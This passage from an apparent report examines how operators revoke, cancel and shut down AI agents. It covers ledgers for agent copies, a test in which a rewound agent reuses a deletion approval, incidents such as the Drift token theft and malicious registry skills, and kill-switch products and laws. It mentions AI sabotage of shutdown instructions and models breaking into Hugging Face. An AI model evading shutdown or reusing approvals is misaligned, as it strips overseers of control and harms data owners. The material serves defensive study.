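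In their October 2026 paper on agents that modify themselves, Zhu and Wang divide an agent's budget among its copies so that they don't each inherit all of it. When an agent produces two successors, an external ledger retires the old agent and splits its remaining budget between them in one transaction. If the old agent had spent 25 of its 100 units, the successors share 75. Successors do not get spent units back. In one test, the successor of an agent that had used 90 units could use only the remaining ten.

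The transaction also has to survive a crash, or the old and new agents might both hold the budget. The researchers interrupted a handover from one agent to its successor at 16 points. After every restart, exactly one of the two agents was active. The ledger was a local prototype, so this doesn't establish how a distributed version would behave.

Copies can do harm together even when each stays within its own limits. For example, if one copy keeps permission to read confidential data and another keeps permission to send messages outside the company, they can cooperate to leak data that neither could leak alone. Zhu and Wang's ledger therefore has to check the permissions of all active copies jointly. A simpler rule that compared each new agent only with its parent's limits gave the right answer in 29 of their 32 test cases. In one of the cases it got wrong, it allowed sibling copies to duplicate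 a permission.

Some designs are meant to detect cloned agents. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), each credential has a counter that must rise with every use. If a service receives a number that isn't higher than the last, it treats the agent as cloned and revokes the credential. That stops the original as well, and the clone may already have acted once. Keeping the key in hardware that no snapshot can copy is better, because the clone then can't sign at all.

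### Restored agents and used approvals

Restoring a sub-agent from an old backup does little harm under Deochake's protocol, since its saved heartbeat has expired. Restoring the parent is much more dangerous because, if it recovers its signing key, it can produce current heartbeats again, and any sub-agent whose credential is still valid regains access. Deochake suggests credentials that last 24 hours, so an operator who restores a compromised parent the same afternoon could restore the whole group's access. Before anyone restores the backup, the operator should destroy the parent's key or remove the matching public key from the services.

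Single-use approvals can become usable again in the same way. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with the coding agent Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and simulated outside services. In their scenario, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent uses the approval. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion. The agent has the approval again but no memory of using it, and the employee tells it to delete another customer's data.

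Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the service checked only the approval's signature, but the service refused every attempt when it kept a record of used approvals. An expiry time alone would not have prevented reuse, because the employee can rewind the agent before the approval expires.

Payments are harder to protect, because a restored agent may not repeat its request exactly. Zheng and colleagues let an agent pay a bill and then crashed it before it recorded the payment. The software restored the agent to the point before the payment, and the model wrote a new request with a new reference number. The simulated bank treated this as a separate payment. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. Wu and colleagues obtained two payments from one approval in a similar attack on an agent built with LangGraph.

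Restoring the service's database from a backup can also return its records to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores credentials. After someone restored the database, a single-use token reappeared and could not be revoked. A company that restores such a server has to add all revocations and used approvals made since the backup before the server answers any requests.

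*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, checks permissions when it starts a new agent from a saved one. It compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that have expired, that the operator has revoked or that allow only a fixed number of uses. Most agent software leaves this check to the developer. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and found no general mechanism that rechecks outside conditions, such as current permissions, after a restore.

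## Incidents in which components were cut off

The tests of heartbeats and restored agents ran on small systems, where the researchers knew how many agents existed and which had stopped. Operators in real incidents rarely know either. The reports they write afterwards are usually the best record of which components the cutoff stopped and which it missed.

### The Drift chat agent

Drift is an AI agent that chats with visitors to companies' websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records, and Drift held a token for each connection. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into the company's code repositories in 2025, moved on to Drift's servers and stole tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the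 attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected.

On 20 August Salesloft announced that it had detected a problem that day and had worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Customers didn't have to do anything, because Salesforce checks those tokens. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, heard of the breach only on 23 August, after the revocation had ended the attacker's access to its account. Before a customer could use Drift with Salesforce again, its administrator had to log in and reapprove the connection.

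Shorter-lived access tokens would probably not have helped much, because the attacker had also stolen the refresh tokens used to obtain new ones. Nobody had a reason to refuse a renewal until someone noticed the theft.

The revocation came too late for Cloudflare's data. The attacker logged in on 12 August, spent several days studying how Cloudflare's records were organised, and on 17 August copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Some customers had pasted credentials into their support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity. Larsen and colleagues saw the attacker search stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Cutting off Drift did nothing to those credentials, so the incident left several kinds of permission to revoke, each in someone else's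 hands:

| Permission | Who could revoke it | When they did |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce | 20 August |
| Drift's tokens for Google email | Google | 28 August |
| Keys that customers had set up themselves | Each customer, at each connected service | Unknown |
| Credentials inside the stolen data | Whoever had issued them | 26–29 August for Cloudflare's 104 |

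The cutoff in the second row took eight days longer because Salesloft first believed that the theft affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. Google then found that on 9 August the attacker had read email in a very small number of accounts. Salesloft could only ask customers to revoke the keys in the third row, and it has published no count of those who did. It took Drift offline altogether on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

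Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product for a few days as a precaution. The security firm Mandiant found evidence of only limited reconnaissance there. The product's users could keep working with the last data they had received, but their new activity didn't reach Salesforce, and they had to reconcile the two sets of records afterwards. This disruption was modest, and far smaller than if the product had stopped completely.

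### Malicious tools in public registries

People install many agent tools from a registry, an online catalogue that anyone can publish to. One was postmark-mcp, a package on the registry npm that let agents send email and impersonated the email service Postmark. The first 15 versions were harmless. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports that version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email, including password reset links and invoices.

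Koi Security found the line and contacted the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installs from npm, but the installed copies kept leaking email. The deletion sent no stop command to those copies, and npm received no acknowledgements from them, because it counts downloads and doesn't track which machines still run a package.

The number of affected users is a guess. ThaiCERT reports over 1,643 downloads in total, but some were of harmless versions, and one machine may download a package many times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that Koi estimated 300 affected organisations by assuming that 20% of 15,000 users were active. That would give 3,000, whereas 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads in Koi's own report is 300, so the 15,000 is probably an error.

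Every copy sent its emails to the same address, so a mail service could have stopped the leak by refusing to deliver to that address, without reaching any copy. Users could also have revoked the key that the package used to send mail.

A larger clean-up followed a few months later at ClawHub, the registry of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading systems, and their instructions tricked users into installing password-stealing programs.

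Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub removed these early skills or marked them as malicious, and had the scanning service VirusTotal check new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* explains that a skill is a folder of code that can work directly with a machine's files once someone enables it. Removing a skill from ClawHub therefore doesn't affect installed copies. Deleting the skill from the machine may not remove the password-stealing program, which is separate software.

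The removal also missed a public copy of the registry that OpenClaw's team kept on GitHub. When the team deleted a skill from ClawHub, the skill stayed in the copy. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight*, many people cloned that copy and so received skills that ClawHub had already withdrawn. A search of the copy for one web address that the attackers used found 40 packages. The Xerox servers had the same problem with deleted names, and a deletion record that spread to the GitHub copy would have prevented it here.

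Removing a skill from a registry does not send a disabling order to the machines that installed it, and this was probably a bigger obstacle than machines failing to respond. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, the largest campaign focused on people who run OpenClaw continuously, often on dedicated machines, which could have received such an order within minutes.

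### Firefox's expired certificate

Firefox runs an add-on only if Mozilla has signed it, a rule introduced in 2015 to keep out malicious add-ons. Each add-on has its own certificate, but nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons relied on the same intermediate certificate, which linked them to a root certificate built into the browser. When the intermediate certificate expired early on 4 May 2019, Firefox could verify almost none of them, as Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains. About 40% to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons, according to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*.

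Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that Mozilla knew when the intermediate certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement. But the team responsible for signing believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. After an earlier incident, Mozilla had switched off the date check for the add-ons' own certificates, and the team didn't realise that Firefox still checked the intermediate one. A test with the computer's clock set forward would have exposed the mistake, but Mozilla's testers had no such test.

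Firefox rechecks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the failure spread gradually. About six hours after the expiry, Mozilla sent out a temporary fix that postponed the recheck. If the rechecks were spread evenly over the day, a quarter of running browsers had lost their add-ons by then. Browsers checked for such fixes only every six hours, so the share would have risen to over a third before the fix reached the rest.

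The real repair had to get past the same check that was disabling everything else:

1. Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so that the existing signatures still matched. The root key was stored offline, and an engineer had to drive to it.
2. Mozilla wrote a small add-on that would install the new certificate in the browser and make Firefox recheck every add-on.
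3. Mozilla signed this add-on with the new certificate, so Firefox could trace its signature to the root and accept it.
4. Mozilla delivered it through Normandy, a system for running experiments in users' browsers. Firefox then found two possible certificates for each old add-on, one expired and one valid, and accepted the valid one.

Mozilla began sending the repair less than nine hours after it learned of the problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. The repair depended on the root certificate, which Firefox still trusted. If that certificate had expired too, Mozilla would have had to update the browser itself.

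The repair didn't reach people who had opted out of experiments or data collection, people on Android, or offices whose network equipment intercepts encrypted traffic. They had to wait for a new version of the browser, and Mozilla told people on some old versions to install a repair by hand. Mozilla released eight versions of the repair add-on and six browser updates, according to its *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019). Some of these corrected defects in earlier, hastily tested fixes. The last fix came out on 24 May, 20 days after the expiry. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored.

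### Chromecasts that phones refused

A Chromecast plugs into a television or speaker and plays what someone sends it from a phone. On 9 March 2025, two models from 2015 stopped working. Apps reported that the device was "untrusted", while newer models kept working, according to 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025). Google (2025) announced two days later that it had found the cause, but in its notices it did not name the cause or say how many devices had failed. Users and independent engineers traced the fault to an intermediate certificate that had expired after ten years.

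The blog mensfeld.pl explains that the phone checks the Chromecast's certificate before connecting. The connection was therefore failing on the phone's side, and the Chromecasts could still accept updates from Google. On 13 March Google began sending them new firmware. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* reports that a user who examined the firmware found only one significant change, a new certificate, valid until 2045, with the same key. Owners could confirm the repair by checking the firmware version.

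Many owners had already tried a factory reset, and several complained on Google's forum that they had done so on Google's own troubleshooting advice. A reset Chromecast needs the Google Home app to get back online. The app couldn't set it up because of the expired certificate, and the device couldn't download the new one without a connection. Google had to change the app as well, and that update did not reach all users until 20 March.

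Meanwhile, owners found that they could complete the setup by setting the phone's date to before 9 March. This worked because expiry was checked against the phone's clock. A slow clock extends a lease in the same way.

### Driverless cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and late answers added to the congestion.

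Waymo told a city hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars around the world, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The company had more than 2,500 cars at the time. Seventy people may be enough when cars run into trouble separately. But if 300 cars requested help at once and each request took a minute to answer, the last car would wait over four minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection, and might need help again at the next traffic light that is out.

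Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives the times from the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | Waymo told reporters that it was still serving the city |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor reported a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| 6 p.m. | Waymo paused the service |
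| Before 7 p.m. | Waymo's teams cleared the reported locations, by the chief executive's later account |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive told the mayor that those locations were clear |

So for well over an hour, the city did not know that the cars it had reported were out of the way. Its emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company magazine investigation. The same account reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes and says people had to move about 60 cars by hand. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, found that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one at the substation.

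The mobile network also failed, CBS News reports, and cars lost contact with Waymo. Most pulled over and parked, but there were 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations. But Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators were wrong to require one. More staff would shorten the queue, but they can't help a car with no signal. A car that can pull over on its own handles both problems, so Riggs has the better remedy for this kind of failure, even if remote help remains useful at other times.

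Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It then changed the software so that cars would cross dark intersections "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. In effect, the change moved this check towards failing open.

### Which state is safe

When a billing service declines a refund, the money stays where it was and the customer can usually wait. But a car that stops in an intersection still occupies the road. It is safe only once it is out of the way, so it has to keep driving for a while after a stop is triggered.

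Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In 2023, a driverless taxi from the company Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her along the road. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit. A car's power supply also limits how long it can wait. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and had to be towed.

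Sometimes withdrawing one function is enough. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after its cars had trouble in construction zones, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. The cars can still use ordinary streets while the company works on the fault.

A software agent that is cut off partway through a task can leave a system unusable. Suppose an agent takes a shop's database offline to update it, and its permission lapses before it has finished. Every further request is refused, including the one that would bring the database back online. The operator could allow the agent a few more calls to finish or undo the job, but a compromised agent could misuse them. It is safer to have separate software restore the database when the agent's permission ends.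 Someone therefore has to decide in advance, for each task, what state the agent may leave behind.

### What the incidents have in common

Apart from the registry removals, these incidents all spread through something that many copies shared, whether a store of tokens, a certificate or a team of 70 people. Sharing also allowed the best of the cutoffs, in which Salesloft and Salesforce could disconnect every customer in one step. Mozilla had tied over 15,000 unrelated add-ons to one expiry date without intending to use it to disable them. If the company in the running example gives each plug-in its own certificate and staggers the expiry dates, a missed renewal will stop only one plug-in.

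The first cutoff or repair usually failed to reach everyone, often for a reason the operator could have known beforehand. Customers held some of Drift's keys, a public copy of ClawHub was on GitHub, and some Firefox users had turned experiments off. Mooney recommends that Mozilla map every channel it uses to deliver code and how many users each one reaches. A company with 10,000 endpoints could draw up such a map in a few days and would then know which endpoints to worry about before any stopped responding.

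Incident reports can't show how often to expect harm from wrongly stopping a component or from leaving one running. Nobody publishes a report when a token expires on schedule and stops a stray agent, or when a laptop loses a permission for ten minutes, and nobody knows how many revocations and expiries these few cases were drawn from. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people notice a wrongful refusal sooner than a wrongful permission. These cases fit that argument, since Firefox users were complaining on social media within hours, while the thief with Drift's tokens had 12 days. This suggests that public reports omit many components that kept running. They also omit most small stoppages, so it is hard to say which harm they understate more.

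The company can measure wrongful stoppages from its own logs. Over a month, 10,000 endpoints provide 300,000 endpoint-days, enough for a good estimate even if only one in 1,000 endpoints wrongly loses a permission each day. Serious compromises are too rare to estimate this way. Even three years without one would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one a year, assuming compromises occur independently at a steady rate.

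## What standards, products and laws promise

A company that can't predict when it will have to disable a component depends on shutoff tools others have already built. Login systems let it revoke tokens, agent protocols let it send cancellations, and security companies sell kill switches. Governments are also starting to write rules for suppliers of the most powerful models.

### Revoking a token

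Many online services give agents tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets software use an account without knowing its password. The software usually holds a short-lived access token, which it attaches to each request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies how a program asks the issuer to cancel either token. It requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends that they support cancelling access tokens.

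How quickly a cancelled access token stops working depends on how services check it. Some tokens are references that the service checks with the issuer at every request, so a cancellation takes effect immediately. Others are self-contained, and the service can check them without contacting the issuer. The issuer then needs another way to notify the service of a cancellation, which the 2013 standard doesn't provide. Suppose one endpoint receives a self-contained access token at 11:50 that lasts an hour, and the company cancels the plug-in's refresh tokens at noon. The billing service may accept that access token until 12:50.

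The issuer's reply is weak evidence too that a token has been cancelled. The issuer sends the same success code if the token was invalid to begin with, because an invalid token can't be used anyway. But if a faulty script cut the last character off 600 tokens before submitting them, it could get 600 success codes while the real tokens kept working. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that even after a correct request, some servers may learn of the cancellation later than others.

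The standard was designed for programs that give up their own tokens, for instance when a user logs out. The request has to come from the program that received the token, and the standard isn't intended as a defence against theft. An operator with 600 silent endpoints may not have copies of their tokens to submit, and would then have to rely on whatever administrative tools the issuer offers. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a common way for a security tool or an outside login provider to ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. If an agent works through an employee's account, this would also disconnect the employee's other software, which is a good reason to give agents their own accounts.

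### Passing a revocation along a chain

The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, publishes the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for telling other organisations about security events such as a revoked login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the foundation, explains that the framework can spread revocations almost in real time. A newer protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets a login provider order a service to end a particular user's session. Both protocols could supply the link between issuer and service that OAuth left out. They still depend on the receiver acting on the message, and Liu and colleagues' receiver B acknowledged its message without acting on it.

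South nevertheless calls revocation largely unsolved when agents delegate to other agents. In token exchange, an agent requests a token with narrower permissions from a central server and gives it to its sub-agent. The server issues every token in the chain, which makes revocation simpler, but each delegation has to wait for the server. With token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can make a narrower copy of its own token without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works offline, but the issuer has no record of which copies exist. If the user later withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear way to pass that on immediately to everyone holding a copy.

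For example, the company's refund agent might give a courier firm's agent a token for one customer's order, and the courier's agent might pass a narrower copy to a subcontractor the company doesn't know about. A service that receives the subcontractor's token can refuse it only if the token shows where it came from and the service has received notice that the company revoked the original.

Because nobody can guarantee prompt revocation across such a chain, South, like Parakhin, recommends limiting how many operations a credential allows. South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. A compromised agent whose tokens no longer work may still be registered with other services that trust it. The operator should therefore delete the agent's identity from every connected system, using the same kind of process as when an employee leaves.

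Most progress since October 2025 has been in drafts and prototypes. Parecki's draft covers a user's tokens at one issuer, but it alone would not find copies that agents made offline. The *VERA* rule determines which agents should lose their authority, and Zhu and Wang's checkpoint checks an agent's whole ancestry before allowing an effect. These designs could solve much of the problem within one company. Across several companies, every service that accepts a delegated token would have to make the same checks, and getting the companies to agree on them may be harder than the technical work.

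### Cancelling a task

An operator may want to stop one task without revoking the agent's access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another, both have a cancel message.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a tool's server should stop working on a cancelled request. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or can't cancel that kind of work. A server that does stop should not reply to the cancelled request, and the agent's software should ignore any reply that arrives afterwards. This avoids confusion when a reply and a cancellation cross in transit, but a successful cancellation can then look the same as a lost one. For example, if a refund goes through despite the cancellation, the software may discard the reply that would have revealed it,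 and the company would have to check the billing service's records.

When the tool runs on a remote server, the agent's software cancels a request by closing the connection, and the server must treat any lost connection as a cancellation. A laptop that drops off the network therefore cancels its pending requests without anyone sending an order. This is close to stopping by default, although a tool that can't interrupt its work will still finish it.

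The Model Context Protocol has a separate extension for long tasks, in which a server first acknowledges a cancel request and then honours it when possible. The documentation calls this "cooperative" because the task may still end some other way. The agent's software can check the task's status afterwards, so an operator can find out whether it ended as cancelled or completed. Both the agent's software and the server must support the extension.

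A2A guarantees about as much. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its A2A cancel call, tells callers to expect no more updates about a task if the agent supports cancellation, but a task can still have effects after its updates stop. Redpanda's manual page *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* also describes cancellation as cooperative, and the command prints the task's final state. Cancel messages are useful for stopping legitimate work that is no longer needed, but a compromised tool can ignore them, so the company should not rely on them in an attack.

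### Off switches on sale

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, has a manual "kill switch" procedure for AI agents. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. After all three steps the agent can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. If tokens last an hour and the three steps take ten minutes, an agent could keep working for up to 70 minutes after the decision.

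Okta's switch has no automatic triggers, though the company plans to add them. It advises customers who need a faster response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. This description is more credible than most marketing because Okta is disclosing a weakness in its own product.

CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that an administrator can use it to stop an agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and bar it from the company's network. The switch will work first at the gateway, and termination on the endpoint will follow "soon". Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* repeats the company's broader claim that defenders can terminate an agent where it runs. A gateway can't stop the plug-in that deletes local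 files. Termination on the endpoint could, but only if CrowdStrike's sensor on that machine receives the order. Both articles rely on CrowdStrike's account of its own product, and neither reports an independent test.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. This is a fair objection to relying on a switch alone, but it applies less to a recall. In the running example, the company already knows which plug-in is faulty but struggles to reach every copy.

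Some rival products can stop an agent without waiting for a person. TechRadar reports that Trust3 AI's switch can trigger when an agent's security score falls below a set level. This should be faster than Okta's procedure, but a scoring error could stop many healthy agents at once. A buyer should ask any vendor what happens to tokens already issued and how the product displays an agent that never received the order to stop.

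### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. These details come from the draft dated 13 July that Lieu's office published.

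The draft applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that includes one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial offerings are exempt. The draft would almost certainly not cover the company in the running example, but it might cover the supplier of that company's model.

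A covered company would have to be able to:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Lieu's office also lists the ability to throttle a system among the requirements. But the draft requires the Secretary only to consider mandating measures such as slowing a model, disabling one capability and returning to an earlier version, so whether companies would have to provide these narrower options depends on later regulations.

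The Secretary could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. These incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last category could cover a lot of ordinary misbehaviour. But the July attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, happened during a test, and Anadolu Agency notes that it might not have triggered these powers.

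After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and its operating records. It must also notify affected users where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify this through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. Requiring both is sensible because a confirmation may be wrong. But the draft sets no deadline for the audit and doesn't explain what a company should confirm if some copies never respond.

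A company that defies an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Companies can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but have to comply in the meantime. The penalties have an exception for a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown that missed some copies because of a software fault might qualify, which would spare the company up to $600 million. The exception encourages companies to look for missed copies and repair them, but it weakens the incentive to have a working switch beforehand.

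The draft doesn't clearly cover copies outside a company's own servers. It requires the ability to shut down "such technology" but never defines "shut down". A developer can't stop a model on someone else's computer after that person has downloaded the weights, so no developer that had released a model's weights could comply if the duty covered those copies. If it doesn't cover them, they would keep running after a shutdown order. The Secretary must consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions, so regulations might settle whether the duty applies to these copies.

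### The dispute over the bill

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsors argue that no existing law requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. They point out that the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down Anthropic's models in June, and they cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. According to Small Wars Journal, Alan Rozenshtein made a related argument in the legal publication Lawfare that the US government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

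Some evidence suggests that people often lack the authority to stop an AI system. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a paper by Oren Perez that analysed 1,213 AI incidents. About 80% had no usable way to stop the system, and in four out of five of those the gap was legal rather than technical. That would be roughly 780 incidents in which someone could have stopped the system but had no clear power to. The figure depends on how Perez classified each incident, and it doesn't show that this bill would have helped.

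Adam Thierer also told Reason that the bill could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies would meet the government's standard and stop there, when they might otherwise compete on safety. That could happen, but competition probably provides little pressure now, because customers can't easily compare off switches that suppliers hardly ever use. Thierer's point that US law does not govern Chinese systems is harder to answer. The bill could shut down an American service while leaving its foreign rivals running.

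In Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier ask what a switch would shut off, and object that it remains unclear who would trigger one and when using it would be justified. Under the draft, the Secretary issues the order and the company carries it out. The draft's criterion for when to do so is unintended goals, which is a very broad category. The draft is weakest on what has to stop, which an engineer would need to know.

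A commentary in CyberScoop argues that mandated controls would create new weaknesses, and compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for phones whose calls the government could decrypt. The comparison is loose, because the bill wouldn't give the government access to companies' servers. But an attacker who took over a company's shutdown system could cut off all its customers, so the system would need strong protection.

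The bill has not become law. It will lapse unless both houses pass it and the president signs it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Related bills are also pending. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents, while the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro.

California may go further than the federal draft on testing. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, with continuing independent checks that the shutoffs work, Financial Express reports. The federal draft requires verification only after an emergency order, when a fault in the switch would already be doing harm.

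### European duties to correct and recall

Article 20 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal applies to systems still in the supply chain, and recall to those already in use. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system.

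Article 14 adds that people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. That requirement fits the lesson of the stalled robotaxis better than a duty only to shut down. But Article 20 doesn't set a completion rate, so a provider whose disabling order reached 9,400 of 10,000 installations couldn't tell from it whether that was enough. The company's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system in any case.

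The definitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 20, were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A provider should check the amended timetable for its type of system before relying on the original date.

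### Copies that nobody can recall

A downloaded model is a set of files that can run without contacting its developer. It needs no token or renewal, so the developer has nothing to revoke. The developer could release the files with software that requires a current permission, but anyone who has the files can remove that check or run the model with other software. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about local devices generally, where an off switch requires outside access to the device and depends on the user not disabling it.

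The available cuts depend on where the model runs and who controls the machine:

| Cut | Agent using a hosted model | Company's agent using a downloaded model | Stranger's agent using a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host stops answering | Stops new decisions by the model | No effect | No effect |
| Company sends a disabling order | Works if the endpoint receives and obeys it | Works if the endpoint receives and obeys it | No effect |
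| Issuer revokes the agent's credentials | Blocks services that check them | Blocks services that check them | Blocks stolen credentials once someone identifies them |
| Service refuses the requests | Works for that service | Works for that service | Works for that service if it can recognise them |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the servers running their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. This stops an agent that uses a hosted model from making new decisions, even if its software ignores every command. If the model runs on the same laptop as the agent, there is no such link to cut, so the company has to isolate or switch off the laptop.

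Nobody can stop all copies of a widely downloaded model. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal off switch is "near impossible" today, and compared using one to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep outside agents from reaching their systems. This is the right division of work because the owner of a billing service, for example, can refuse an unknown agent's requests without knowing where it runs.

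Refusing credentials stops only agents that need them. Anadolu Agency reports that in July, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Revoking the credentials would not have fixed the flaw. A service facing such an agent has to repair its software or block the agent's traffic, as it would with a human intruder.

Someone can also remain legally responsible for an agent after losing technical control of it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current agent protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper also reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A court could therefore judge a developer's controls before Congress passes any rule about off switches.

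### Testing the stop before deployment

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run a stand-down drill before they give agents access to any of their systems. The drill checks whether agents told to stop have lost their access and stopped all activity.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests how a broadband company could do this. With small additions for the running example, the drill would go as follows:

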